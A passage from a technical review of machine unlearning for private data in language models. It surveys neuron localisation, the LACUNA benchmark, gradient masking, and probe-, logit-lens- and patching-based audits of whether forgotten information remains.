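The localisation methods find private text in different places. DEPN found most of its privacy neurons in the top layers of BERT. Chen, Hu and colleagues, who trained a switch for every neuron, found them across all layers of GPT-Neo. The neurons that JEPA-PRUNE selected were in different places depending on the dataset. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the teams studied different models and texts, and the last two also counted attention units. The first two methods could also select different neurons in the same model, because DEPN scores each neuron alone, while the trained switches pick out a set that works together.

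Nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether the altered weights are the ones that store the information, because ordinary training leaves no record of which weights store which email. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to treat one method's map of where information is stored as the truth and judge other methods against it. A match would show only that the two methods agree, and both may be wrong.

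Switching off the chosen neurons is also a weaker test of where the information is stored than it seems. DEPN's score estimates how much less likely a phone number becomes when the developer switches off one neuron. If the number does become less likely, that confirms the estimate, but the neuron may store nothing about that number. It may help the model write digits in any context, or pass on what an earlier layer retrieved. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ask how strong the evidence from such edits is. Researchers need, at least, to compare the result with the effect of switching off other neurons. For DEPN, switching off random neurons produced about half the effect.

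### Planting text in chosen neurons

One way to avoid this circularity is to decide in advance where the model will store something. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, using 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a small random set of neurons and trained only those neurons' output columns until the model had memorised the sentence. They then ran five localisation methods and counted how many of the chosen neurons each one found.

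The five methods included integrated gradients, on which DEPN is based, and Hard Concrete, which trains switches much as Chen, Hu and colleagues did. A second test used text that the models had memorised in pre-training. Nobody knows where the models store this text, so the researchers switched off the neurons each method selected and checked whether the model lost the target passage and kept the others.

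Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, which suggests that the methods detect something real. Hard Concrete did especially well. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, switching off the 0.5% of neurons it selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target tokens on average. But none of the methods could erase one passage without damaging the model's memory of others. Chang and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons also help the model recite other memorised text. This would explain why REVS and similar edits made models lose addresses that were not among their targets.

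### Edits that work in the wrong place

Causal tracing, a localisation method associated with the fact-editing methods ROME and MEMIT, adds noise to the subject of a factual prompt so that the model loses the answer. It then restores the original activations in one place at a time to find where this brings the answer back. Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could change a fact by editing weights outside the locations that such methods had identified. How well an edit to a given layer worked was essentially unrelated to the tracing result for that layer.

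They also tried four variants of the editing task, hoping to align tracing and editing more closely. In one variant, tracing results were related to editing success. Even then, always editing a feed-forward block in the early or middle layers worked better than using the tracing results to choose where to edit.

All blocks add their outputs to the same running sum, so a change in one layer can cancel what another layer contributes. That may be enough for correcting a fact, but private data would remain stored in the other layer's weights.

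Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning. They used NPO to remove 10% of TOFU's invented authors from two models, but let it change only 10% of the neurons' output columns. They chose the columns using three localisation methods and, for comparison, at random. The Activations method relies on how strongly neurons respond to the text. MemFlex selects the parts of the model where the gradients for the forget and retain sets diverge. WAGLE scores individual weights, but the team adapted both it and MemFlex to score columns.

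The trade-off score in the table, computed from extraction strength, summarises forgetting and retention over the whole unlearning run. Higher scores are better. The table gives forget quality as a logarithm, measured when utility had fallen to 95% of its original level. Values closer to zero are better.

| Choice of columns | Llama 3.1 8B: trade-off | Llama 3.1 8B: forget quality | OLMo 2 7B: trade-off | OLMo 2 7B: forget quality |
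|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

Random columns did best on every measure, although some of the differences are small. None of the versions forgot much. Their forget-quality scores are all far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so a statistical test could easily distinguish each model from a retrained one.

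The localisation methods might have picked the wrong columns. To rule this out, the team trained a model on the retain set, chose 10% of its columns at random and trained only those on the forget set. They then unlearned the forget set by changing either those columns or an equally large random set outside them, using four unlearning methods, two models and five random seeds. The choice of columns made no statistically significant difference in any combination (the smallest p-value was 0.31). With NPO on Llama, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the true columns and 0.625 for the wrong ones.

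Lee and colleagues also trained each feed-forward block to match its output in the model that had never learned the forget set. Changing the wrong columns reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the correct ones. They conclude that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work.

That conclusion holds for the model's outputs. But when the team changed only the wrong columns, the columns that stored the forget set stayed unchanged. The experiment therefore also shows that output tests can't distinguish a model that has lost the information from one that still stores it and cancels its effect elsewhere.

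Ordinary unlearning seems to leave the weights that store the information largely unchanged. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, located weight-matrix columns that encode particular concepts in two open-weight models and collected hundreds of them in a benchmark. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these columns and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Removing the columns directly removed the knowledge and made the model less susceptible to adversarial prompts.

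### Evidence that location matters

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that causal tracing failed because it measures effects on the output, and so favours components that extract an answer and put it into the required form. Many facts share these components, and editing them to remove one fact leaves that fact available by another route. The team instead targeted the earlier stage, where the model looks the fact up.

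They used facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. At each layer of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier to predict the athlete's sport from the activations. The model was evidently adding the sport to its representation of the athlete in the layers where the classifier's accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned the model to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the feed-forward blocks in those layers, and compared this with editing places chosen by causal tracing and with editing the whole model.

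Edits to the lookup layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, where the model chose the new answer more often by over 40 percentage points. The team also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining restored up to 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so the 63% overstates how much the model recovered. The 20% is below that rate, which suggests that the edited model still preferred the false answers.

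The relearning result comes from this one task. In the other tasks, the original answers came back too easily or not at all, whichever weights the team had edited. The result also may not apply to private text. An athlete's name leads to one of a few well-known categories, whereas a model often recites an email address as part of a longer passage that may not contain the owner's name. Finding the lookup layers for such a passage would take a different method. Guo and colleagues needed a different method even for a more varied set of facts, because the answers did not fall into a few categories.

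In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report benefits from better localisation. Their method extracts two circuits, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. Each consists of the components and connections that the model needs to respond to that set. The method treats each circuit as a network of logic gates. If a component needs both of its inputs, changing one is enough to disable it, but if either input suffices, both have to change. A solver then looks for a combination of changes that breaks the forget circuit and preserves the retain circuit. The method trains the components that it can safely change only to forget, and trains those that both circuits need, which the team calls conflict neurons, on both sets.

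In one test, the team removed knowledge useful for cyberattacks from a 7-billion-parameter model while trying to preserve its ability to judge the sentiment of a text. Accuracy on the sentiment task was 91% after CLUE, 73% when DEPN's localisation guided the same kind of training, and 57% when MEMIT's did. CLUE also reduced accuracy on the cyberattack questions, which was the aim, slightly more than the other two did.

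CLUE lowered average accuracy on unrelated tasks from 62% to 39%, about the same as with DEPN. It also changed 55–58% of the model's parameters, while the other localisation methods in the comparison changed 74–90%. A "neuron" in this paper can be a whole weight matrix in an attention head, so its version of DEPN has little in common with the original, which switched off 200 feed-forward neurons. The main comparison didn't use personal data or include a run that changed the same number of random components. The paper's most useful finding for privacy may be how much the two circuits overlap. In the sentiment test, 44% of neurons were in both circuits ("conflict neurons"), while fewer than 4% served only the forget set.

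The four researchers who wrote CLUE later tested random components in a study with two more colleagues, *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned models on various tasks, changing either the components that localisation had selected or the same number chosen at random. On an arithmetic task, both approaches beat training the whole model, but the selected components did not do substantially better than the random ones. The benefit apparently came from changing fewer weights.

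When the team unlearned hazardous biology knowledge, localisation helped slightly. Compared with random components, selected ones raised the share of wrong answers, which should be high, from 71.6% to 73.6%, and accuracy on the task to be kept from 44.1% to 45.7%. The team's explanation is that the important components change during training, so a selection made beforehand goes out of date. Feed-forward blocks, where models are thought to store most factual knowledge, change less than attention blocks. This explanation would not apply to switching off a neuron, which involves no training, but the team reports that the same conclusions hold for knowledge editing.

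### Neurons or single weights

If several memorised passages share a neuron, a method might separate them by deleting only some of the neuron's weights. In Llama 3 8B, a neuron's output column contains 4,096 weights. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 methods, mainly on very small models that had been made to memorise artificial passages. The methods included removing neurons, removing individual weights, training with a regulariser that discourages memorisation, and fine-tuning the finished model.

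In one kind of artificial passage, the team had randomly altered some of the tokens. In the other, a trigger made the model repeat one token until the end. The five neuron-level methods were the ones Chang and colleagues had tested. The best weight-level method, Balanced Subnet, trains a switch for every weight and penalises choosing weights needed for other text. The table shows results for a four-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text.

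| Treatment | Altered passages recited | Perplexity | Trigger passages recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the other text | 0% | 51.7 | 0% | 57.6 |
| Neurons: integrated gradients | 0% | 64.5 | 100% | 63.1 |
| Neurons: Hard Concrete | 0% | 69.9 | 100% | 63.0 |
| Neurons: switching off one at a time | 0% | 57.3 | 100% | 63.0 |
| Weights: Subnet | 0% | 60.4 | 96.8% | 109.8 |
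| Weights: Balanced Subnet | 0% | 57.2 | 0% | 71.9 |

All five neuron-level methods failed completely on the trigger passages in this model, although three of them removed nearly all memorisation of such passages in a model trained on number sequences. Editing single weights was not enough by itself either. Subnet, which has no penalty for selecting weights the model needs for other text, barely reduced the recitals and badly damaged the model. On the altered passages, the best neuron-level method matched Balanced Subnet. In larger Pythia models, the best weight-level methods reduced memorisation of passages from the Pile more than the best neuron-level ones.

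Regularisers were slow and unreliable. On the number sequences, the best one cut recital of altered passages from 34.7% to 0.05%, but it added four hours to training and had no effect on the trigger passages. Fine-tuning on the rest of the data worked very well in the language model but took about an hour, compared with 93 seconds for Balanced Subnet on the altered passages. Fine-tuning may also work less well on real leaks; Gu and colleagues found this with the Enron emails.

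These percentages count only exact recitations under greedy decoding, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the treatment deleted the weights that store a passage.

### LACUNA: synthetic people in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to measure directly whether the altered weights are the ones that store personal information. They took 1,200 invented people from a synthetic dataset, each with details such as an email address, phone number, birth city and driver's licence number, and divided them into six groups. They then continued pre-training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mix of ordinary text, texts about these people, and questions and answers about them.

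Training on ordinary text could change every weight, but training on text about a person could change only the weights reserved for that person's group. Each group had a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. The team excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks from the eligible weights. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise enough of the details to be useful.

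The forget set and the retain set each contained three groups. For each type of detail, the team selected 100 people to forget and 100 to retain. The model had memorised all of their details. The team tested SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. In its original form, MemFlex selects larger modules and trains only those. A fourth method, the oracle, was given the true location of the information. It applied gradient difference, one of the simplest unlearning losses, only to the weights reserved for the forget set.

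To measure precision, the team gave each weight a score for how much unlearning had changed it or moved it back towards its earlier value. For example, if memorisation moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.14 and unlearning moved it back to 0.11, one of the scores would be

(0.04 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 0.75

Precision is then

AUC = probability that a random weight inside the true region scores higher than a random weight outside it

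A method that ignores location gets an AUC of 0.5. The team tried several kinds of score and reported the highest AUC for each method. The table shows the results for email addresses. "Still correct" is the memorisation accuracy on the forgotten answers. The last column for each model shows the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | 1B: still correct | 1B: AUC | 1B: MMLU | 7B: still correct | 7B: AUC | 7B: MMLU |
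|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 | +0.1 | 37.1% | 0.500 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 | −1.5 | 1.6% | 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 | −1.8 | 9.8% | 0.512 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 0.915 | −1.2 | 1.6% | 0.911 | −1.5 |

None of the three real methods altered the right weights much more often than chance. SimNPO scored highest, at 0.515, and removed much of the information from the output, but it ruined the larger model's general knowledge. AlphaEdit could not separate the two groups of people in the smaller model, where only 58.8% of the tokens in the retained answers were correct. With MemFlex, 98% of the tokens in the retained answers remained the model's top choice, but the average probability of a retained answer was only 1.7%.

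The oracle changed nothing outside the true region, yet its AUC is below 1, probably because it left some weights inside the region unchanged. If the score were the size of the change, an AUC of 0.915 would mean that about 17% of the region's weights had not changed.

Knowing where the information was stored did not always produce the most forgetting. In the smaller model, the oracle left 6.3% of phone number tokens correct, compared with 1.7% for SimNPO. In the larger model, the oracle left 11.0% correct and SimNPO 1.1%, though SimNPO again lowered the MMLU score by about 30 points.

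### What resurfaced

The team then fine-tuned each treated model on question-and-answer pairs about other invented people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They asked for the details of each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times and counted the people whose details appeared at least once. A large share of the forgotten email addresses reappeared after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle. The fine-tuning data contained none of these addresses, so the treated models must still have stored them in some form.

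This is the best evidence so far that editing the weights that store private text protects it better than suppressing it through other weights. It also suggests why Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing where the information was stored. They tested only the models' outputs immediately after treatment, whereas the advantage in LACUNA was clearest after further training.

The evidence has gaps, though. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, even though its precision was near chance. In the larger model, the attack recovered no phone numbers after MemFlex. That model leaked much less overall, and the team could not tell whether this was because of its size or because the attack was weak. The addresses that remained after SimNPO and after the oracle belonged mostly to the same people, so some details may be harder to remove.

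LACUNA also lacks the comparison that Lee and colleagues made by applying the same loss to an equally large set of wrong weights. The oracle differs from SimNPO in both its loss and the weights it changes. Part of the oracle's advantage may come from changing only about 15% of the eligible weights, since *Navigating by Old Maps* found that restricting changes to randomly chosen weights can also help.

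The storage was also artificial. LACUNA scattered each group's details over random single weights and kept the forget and retain sets apart, while ordinary training may spread a phone number across many weights and mix it with other text. The scattering also makes LACUNA a poor test of neuron editing. The proportion of reserved weights is roughly the same in every neuron's column, so a method that switches off whole columns would change reserved and unreserved weights alike, whichever columns it chose. The comparison included none of the privacy-neuron methods. In early trials, the team also tried reserving entire neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the details about as well. A version of LACUNA built that way would be a better test of neuron editing.

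The task was also easier than a real deletion request. The team always tested the methods on forgetting one type of detail and retaining another, such as some people's email addresses and other people's driver's licence numbers. Some methods had done poorly in early trials when the details to forget and retain were of the same type. A developer who receives Maria's request has to remove her address and keep her colleagues' addresses, which are the same type of detail.

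### Confining private text during training

Because it is so uncertain where a trained model stores information, Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers training on sensitive data could confine what the model memorises to particular weights from the start. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. Evžen Wybitul, who helped develop it, and two colleagues describe a successor, selective gradient masking, in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026).

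In their version, the developer reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in every block. Training on labelled examples, here Wikipedia articles on biology, changes only the reserved part. For a random tenth of the other articles, the developer switches the reserved part off during training, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. The developer trains the whole model on the remaining articles. In the original method, the developer deletes the reserved part after training. For an open-weight model, this would happen before publication, so users would never receive those weights.

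Wybitul and colleagues kept the reserved part and tested whether the separation made ordinary unlearning easier. They trained six models with 254 million parameters, varying the share of training steps that used selective masking from none to all, and then applied three unlearning methods that did not use the location of the reserved part. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models suffered about a quarter of the damage to other knowledge under a form of gradient ascent and under RMU. Under the third method, the damage was only 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped. Selective masking may have changed other properties of the models too, but the result fits what Chang and colleagues and CLUE found about shared neurons. The extent to which private text shares weights with other knowledge may matter as much as which weights store it.

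Confining memorised information to designated weights can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested a scheme that assigns a few weights to each training example and discards them at the end of training. It stopped their model of number sequences from reciting altered passages, but accuracy on the ordinary task was 41.6%, compared with 97.0% for a model trained normally.

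Confinement also requires the developer to recognise personal text before training on it, and the developer could then delete that text instead. Confinement would be worth the extra work if it also captured personal text that the detectors missed. With gradient routing, unlabelled text on a topic tends to end up in the same reserved weights as labelled text, which researchers call absorption. That makes sense for biology articles, which have much in common. But an unlabelled phone number shares only its format with the labelled ones, not its digits, so the rest of the model may still memorise it.

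## Reading removed information in the hidden layers

A model that no longer outputs Maria's address may still compute it in its hidden layers, because a later block can cancel what an earlier one added. Anyone with white-box access can look for traces of it by applying the logit lens to the hidden vectors or by training a small program to read them.

### Twenty guesses

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, count a deletion as failed if an attacker can draw up a short list of candidates that contains the answer. If yᵢ is the answer to question i and Cᵢ is a list of B candidates, then

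attack success at B = share of questions for which yᵢ is in Cᵢ

An attacker often needs only a list of candidates. Someone breaking into an account can try several passwords, and someone harassing a person can write to several possible email addresses at once. A person who has asked for her data to be deleted would also object if the model reliably gave her work address as one of ten candidates.

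The team built the lists in three ways. Two attacks use the logit lens to find tokens that rank high in the hidden layers or whose scores change sharply between layers. These attacks work because a deleted answer often ranks high in the middle layers and then drops out of the top ranks. Ashuach and colleagues later adapted both attacks to test REVS. The third attack needs only the model's output. A second model rewords the question, and the attacker samples answers to the new versions.

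Patil and colleagues used ordinary facts, such as the country of the Autonomous University of Madrid, as stand-ins for private ones. They chose facts that GPT-J could state and that had one-token answers, deleted them one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, and attacked each edited model, allowing 20 candidate answers per attack. The table gives the success rates for 587 facts from the CounterFact dataset. The hidden-layer columns show the better of the two attacks.

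| What the edit trains the model to do | ROME: hidden layers | ROME: rewording | MEMIT: hidden layers | MEMIT: rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 37.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 49.3% |
| Give a false answer | 99.8% | 20.1% | 98.8% | 36.4% |
| Make the true answer less likely | 25.4% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Keep the true answer out of the top ranks in several layers | 20.3% | 27.8% | 38.3% | 42.8% |
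| Make all tokens equally likely in several layers | 2.4% | 27.9% | 39.0% | 50.8% |

The last two rows show the team's own defences against attacks on the hidden layers. The better one cut the attacks' success rate from 38% to 2.4% with ROME, but with MEMIT more than a third of the deleted facts remained readable under either defence. Neither defence did much against reworded questions. The team also tried deleting each fact from several reworded questions at once, but this failed whenever the attacker used a wording that was not in the edit. More forceful edits made rewording less successful but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points.

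Training models to give false answers did almost nothing to protect the real answers in the hidden layers. This may be because a model trained to name the wrong country still ranks countries highly, including the right one. Defences such as Proactive Privacy Amnesia, which trains the model on an invented phone number, may have the same weakness, although Proactive Privacy Amnesia also lowers the probability of one of the real number's tokens.

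These rates do not carry over directly to private strings. A model that had never learned where the Autonomous University of Madrid is would probably still have Spain among its top 20 guesses, and the study did not measure how often that happens. A phone number is harder to guess and usually takes several tokens. If an attacker has 20 candidates for each of four tokens, there are 160,000 combinations to try. But after the "dummy" edit with ROME, the attacker got the right answer 18% of the time with a single guess, which would be a serious privacy failure if the answer were someone's phone number.

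### Information the logit lens misses

The logit lens can also miss information, because it reads a hidden vector only through the model's unembedding matrix U. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vector can carry information that this matrix does not pick up. If Uv has the same value for every token, moving the hidden vector along the direction v raises all the token scores equally, and the change cancels out when the model converts scores into probabilities. The position along v could therefore encode Maria's address without affecting the output.

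Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that, for any model, one can build another with identical outputs whose hidden layer also contains everything the original computed, connected to the output by weights of zero. Testing outputs alone therefore cannot prove that information is gone. Both arguments show only that information can remain hidden, so researchers have to check whether it does in treated models.

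They usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from the hidden vectors. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to predict whether a text belonged to the forget set. They wanted to know how much of this information the original and the treated model share. They trained one probe on the original model's final hidden vectors and another on the treated model's, and pushed the two towards the same predictions. With Y for membership of the forget set and H for uncertainty in bits, the shared information is

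residual knowledge = H(Y) − average uncertainty about Y left after the two probes' predictions

If half the texts come from the forget set, H(Y) is 1 bit. A score of 1 then means that both probes always recognise the forget set, and a score of 0 means that their shared predictions are no better than guessing.

On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. Gemma and Qwen models gave similar results. The score correlated at 0.45 to 0.71 with the success of two attacks that try to bring back the forgotten material. A standard membership inference score correlated with their success at 0.24 to 0.51.

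The exact values are less reliable than the ranking. By the study's definitions, the residual knowledge and the knowledge removed should add up to the total in the original model, so the sum should be the same for every method. For Llama, however, the sum of the printed figures ranges from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU.

The probes also recover very little. They may reveal that Maria's email was in the forget set, which is itself a privacy leak, but not her address. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a probe at each layer to write out the forgotten answers. They trained on 80% of the forget set's questions and answers and tested on the rest. In one example from MUSE's news articles, a model treated with NPO gave the year of a party as 2004, while the layer 28 probe gave the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the probes generally recovered more of the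 forgotten information than the models' own outputs did.

The two studies disagree about RMU. It left the least residual knowledge in Goel and colleagues' audit, but in Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests on hazardous biology, probes recovered more after RMU than after the other methods. The studies used different data and looked for different things. Goel and colleagues also measured residual knowledge only in the final hidden vectors, but RMU scrambles the signal partway through the network and may leave it readable before that point.

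Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a defence, PARS, which repeatedly trains probes to extract the forgotten text and then trains the model to make those probes fail. Its benefit on TOFU was modest. When they sampled 64 answers to each question, the leakage score was 84.3 before unlearning, 75.9 after NPO and 73.7 after PARS. PARS therefore reduced the original model's score by about 13%, far less than the 82.7% reported in the paper's introduction.

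### What a probe learns for itself

A probe can get an answer right without reading it from the hidden vectors, because it also learns from its own training data. The TOFU forget set in the PARS study has 20 questions on each of 20 authors. If the researchers split it at random by question, the probe would train on about 16 answers about each author and could use them to guess the other four. Goel and colleagues' probes have a related problem. If the forgotten texts differ from the others in topic or style, a probe can tell the two groups apart even in a model that was never trained on the forgotten texts.

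Experiments with image classifiers show how large this effect can be. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed one of ten image classes and trained a probe on the last hidden layer with examples of all ten. In a model retrained without the missing class, the probe still recognised 77% of that class's images, so features learned from the other nine were evidently enough to identify it. After unlearning with random labels, the figure was 92%, which suggests that some information about the class remained. After a form of gradient ascent, it was 67%, lower than in the retrained model. Without the retrained model for comparison, both results would have looked like failures to forget.

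Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend retraining several models with different random seeds and comparing the treated model with their range at every layer. A probe score far above the range means the method has hidden the information. A score far below it means the method has erased more than retraining would, which can also reveal the deletion. All the models must be compared using the same probe and training settings. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a probe on the same ten-class dataset recovered only 45% of the missing class from a retrained model, not 77%, so a figure from one study cannot serve as the baseline for another.

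Goel and colleagues used this control. Their retrained models had residual knowledge of only 0.002 to 0.003 bits, so differences between the texts themselves cannot explain the 0.41 bits left by gradient ascent. Reisizadeh and colleagues compared their treated models with the original but not with a retrained one, so it is hard to tell how much of their probes' output was left over from the model's original training. Patil and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using the model's own unembedding matrix, which cannot learn answers from a probe's training data, but they too lacked a baseline for guessable facts.

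For random identifiers such as phone numbers, a simpler control is to train the probe on some people's numbers and test it on other people's. The probe cannot have learned Maria's last seven digits from her colleagues' numbers, so if it produces them, those digits must have been in the hidden vectors.

### Patching hidden vectors into the original model

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses the original model instead of a trained probe to read the hidden vectors. Lee, Kim and Jo run the original model on a question and its correct answer. At one layer, they replace the hidden vectors used to predict the answer with those from another model, then let the original model's remaining layers finish the calculation. If the inserted vectors lack the information, the answer becomes less likely.

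They do this first with a retrained model and then with the treated one. If D_retrained and D_treated are the resulting drops in the answer's average log-probability per token, the share erased at that layer is

erased share = D_treated / D_retrained, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The unlearning depth score averages this share over the layers where the retrained model causes a drop of more than 0.05, giving more weight to layers with larger drops. A score of 0 means the information is intact, and 1 means the treated model lacks it as much as the retrained model does. Whatever the original model can supply by itself is the same in both runs, so the comparison corrects for it.

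In one example, the researchers trained a model to prefer "I don't know" to the answer "historical fiction". At layer 9, the retrained model's vectors lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.346 and the treated model's by only 0.039, so the erased share was 0.11. The score over all layers was 0.21. A version of the score based on the logit lens gave 0.80, wrongly suggesting that most of the information was gone. The training had apparently changed the form of the hidden vectors so that the unembedding matrix could no longer decode the answer from them, but the original model's later layers still could.

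The team validated the score on 30 models that had seen the forget set and 30 that had not. A randomly chosen model without the information scored higher than one with it 97% of the time, compared with 93% for the logit-lens version. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best. The team then scored 150 versions of Llama 3.2 1B that had been treated to forget 10% of TOFU's authors, using eight methods and many settings. For each method, the table shows the depth score of the version that best balanced forgetting, privacy and utility in output tests. The last column gives Goel and colleagues' results for the larger Llama model.

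| Method | Depth score, Llama 1B (higher is better) | Residual knowledge in bits, Llama 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| UNDIAL (training on adjusted token scores) | 0.87 | – |
| AltPO (preference for plausible alternatives) | 0.82 | – |
| SimNPO | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 0.69 | – |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.32 |
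| Ordinary training on "I don't know" | 0.25 | – |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO passed the 0.77 threshold, but UNDIAL did very badly on membership inference. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO rank in the same order in both audits, but the results for RMU again differ.

Ordinary training on refusals left the most information in the model. In one model trained this way, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but only 0.03 for people's names and 0.05 for biographical details, the categories closest to personal information. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that learning to say "I don't know" instead of "yes" changes deeper layers because the two answers partly contradict each other, whereas "I don't know" doesn't contradict a name, so the model can learn that refusal by changing little more than its output.

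The score cannot exceed 1, so it cannot flag a method that erases suspiciously more than retraining would. It also needs a retrained model, which rarely exists for a model trained on the Pile. Leaving out the first stage barely changes the ranking of the 150 models (the rank correlation is 0.994). But the result no longer has a fixed scale, so a developer could tell which method erases more but not whether it erases enough.

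### Unchanged columns, changed activations

If the hidden vectors still contain the answer, some weights must still be producing it. A 2024 experiment traced the effect of unlearning to the activations of neurons rather than their output columns. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used gradient difference and preference training to remove well-known concepts from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They then restored one part of the original model at a time, in five neighbouring layers, and measured how far the token scores moved back:

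recovery = 1 − (distance from the original scores after restoring / distance before restoring)

Restoring the original output columns recovered less than 0.001, regardless of layer, while restoring the original activations in the last two or three layers recovered at least 0.8. The team concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model retrieves information and leaves the stored information largely unchanged.

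The result for the columns is good evidence that the treatment did not work by rewriting the columns. The result for the activations is weaker evidence, because the activations came from the original model and may already have contained the answer. High recovery shows that the treatment's effect passes through these activations, but not that the treated model could still have produced them.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* found that unlearning barely changes the columns that encode a concept. An earlier version, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2024), describes how the team chose these columns. They first looked for columns whose top tokens clearly belonged to one concept. A Harry Potter column in Llama 2, for example, favoured "Hog", "Vol", "Herm" and "wand". They then added noise to each column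 and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed much more than its answers about others. This left 105 columns in Llama 2 7B and 180 in OLMo 7B.

The table shows results for Llama. Token overlap compares a column's top 200 tokens before and after treatment. A value of 0.98 means about 198 are the same. The last two columns compare the model's answers with its original ones, where 1 means identical.

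| Treatment | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| MEMIT, dummy answer | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Damaging the column itself | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Damaging a single column affected the answers less than the other treatments did, presumably because the model also stores the concept elsewhere. Damaging a randomly chosen column had almost no effect on the answers.

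The team also tested whether prompts designed to get round unlearning make the model use the intact columns again. After unlearning with gradient difference, one such prompt raised the average activation of the concept's neuron from 2.14 to 3.07, above the original model's normal level of 2.50. But the same prompt raised the original model's activation by a similar amount, to 3.34, so it seems to strengthen the concept in general rather than specifically reverse the unlearning.

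A private string would be harder to check this way. The team chose concepts because each had one clear, influential column, and Harry Potter appears in a vast number of training documents. Nobody has shown that an address from one person's email signature has its own column. Its digits may depend on many neurons that are also used for other numbers, and the top tokens of those neurons would not reveal whose address it is.

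### Who could use these methods

Most of these methods are better suited to auditors than to attackers, because they need information that an attacker would lack.

| Study | What the test recovers | What the tester needs besides the treated model | Compared with a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | The answer, among 20 candidates | A question about the fact | No |
| Goel and colleagues | Whether a text was in the forget set | The original model and labelled texts | Yes |
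| Reisizadeh and colleagues | The answer | Many of the forgotten answers | No |
| Lee, Kim and Jo | How much of the answer's information remains | The original model and the answer | Yes |
| Hong, Yu and colleagues | Whether a known column has changed | The original model and the column's location | No |

Among these tests, only Patil and colleagues' attacks work for someone who has only the treated model and a question, but they are the least able to read information in an unfamiliar form. The other tests require the original model or the answer. An attacker with the original model can usually just prompt it, and one who already has the answer doesn't need to extract it.

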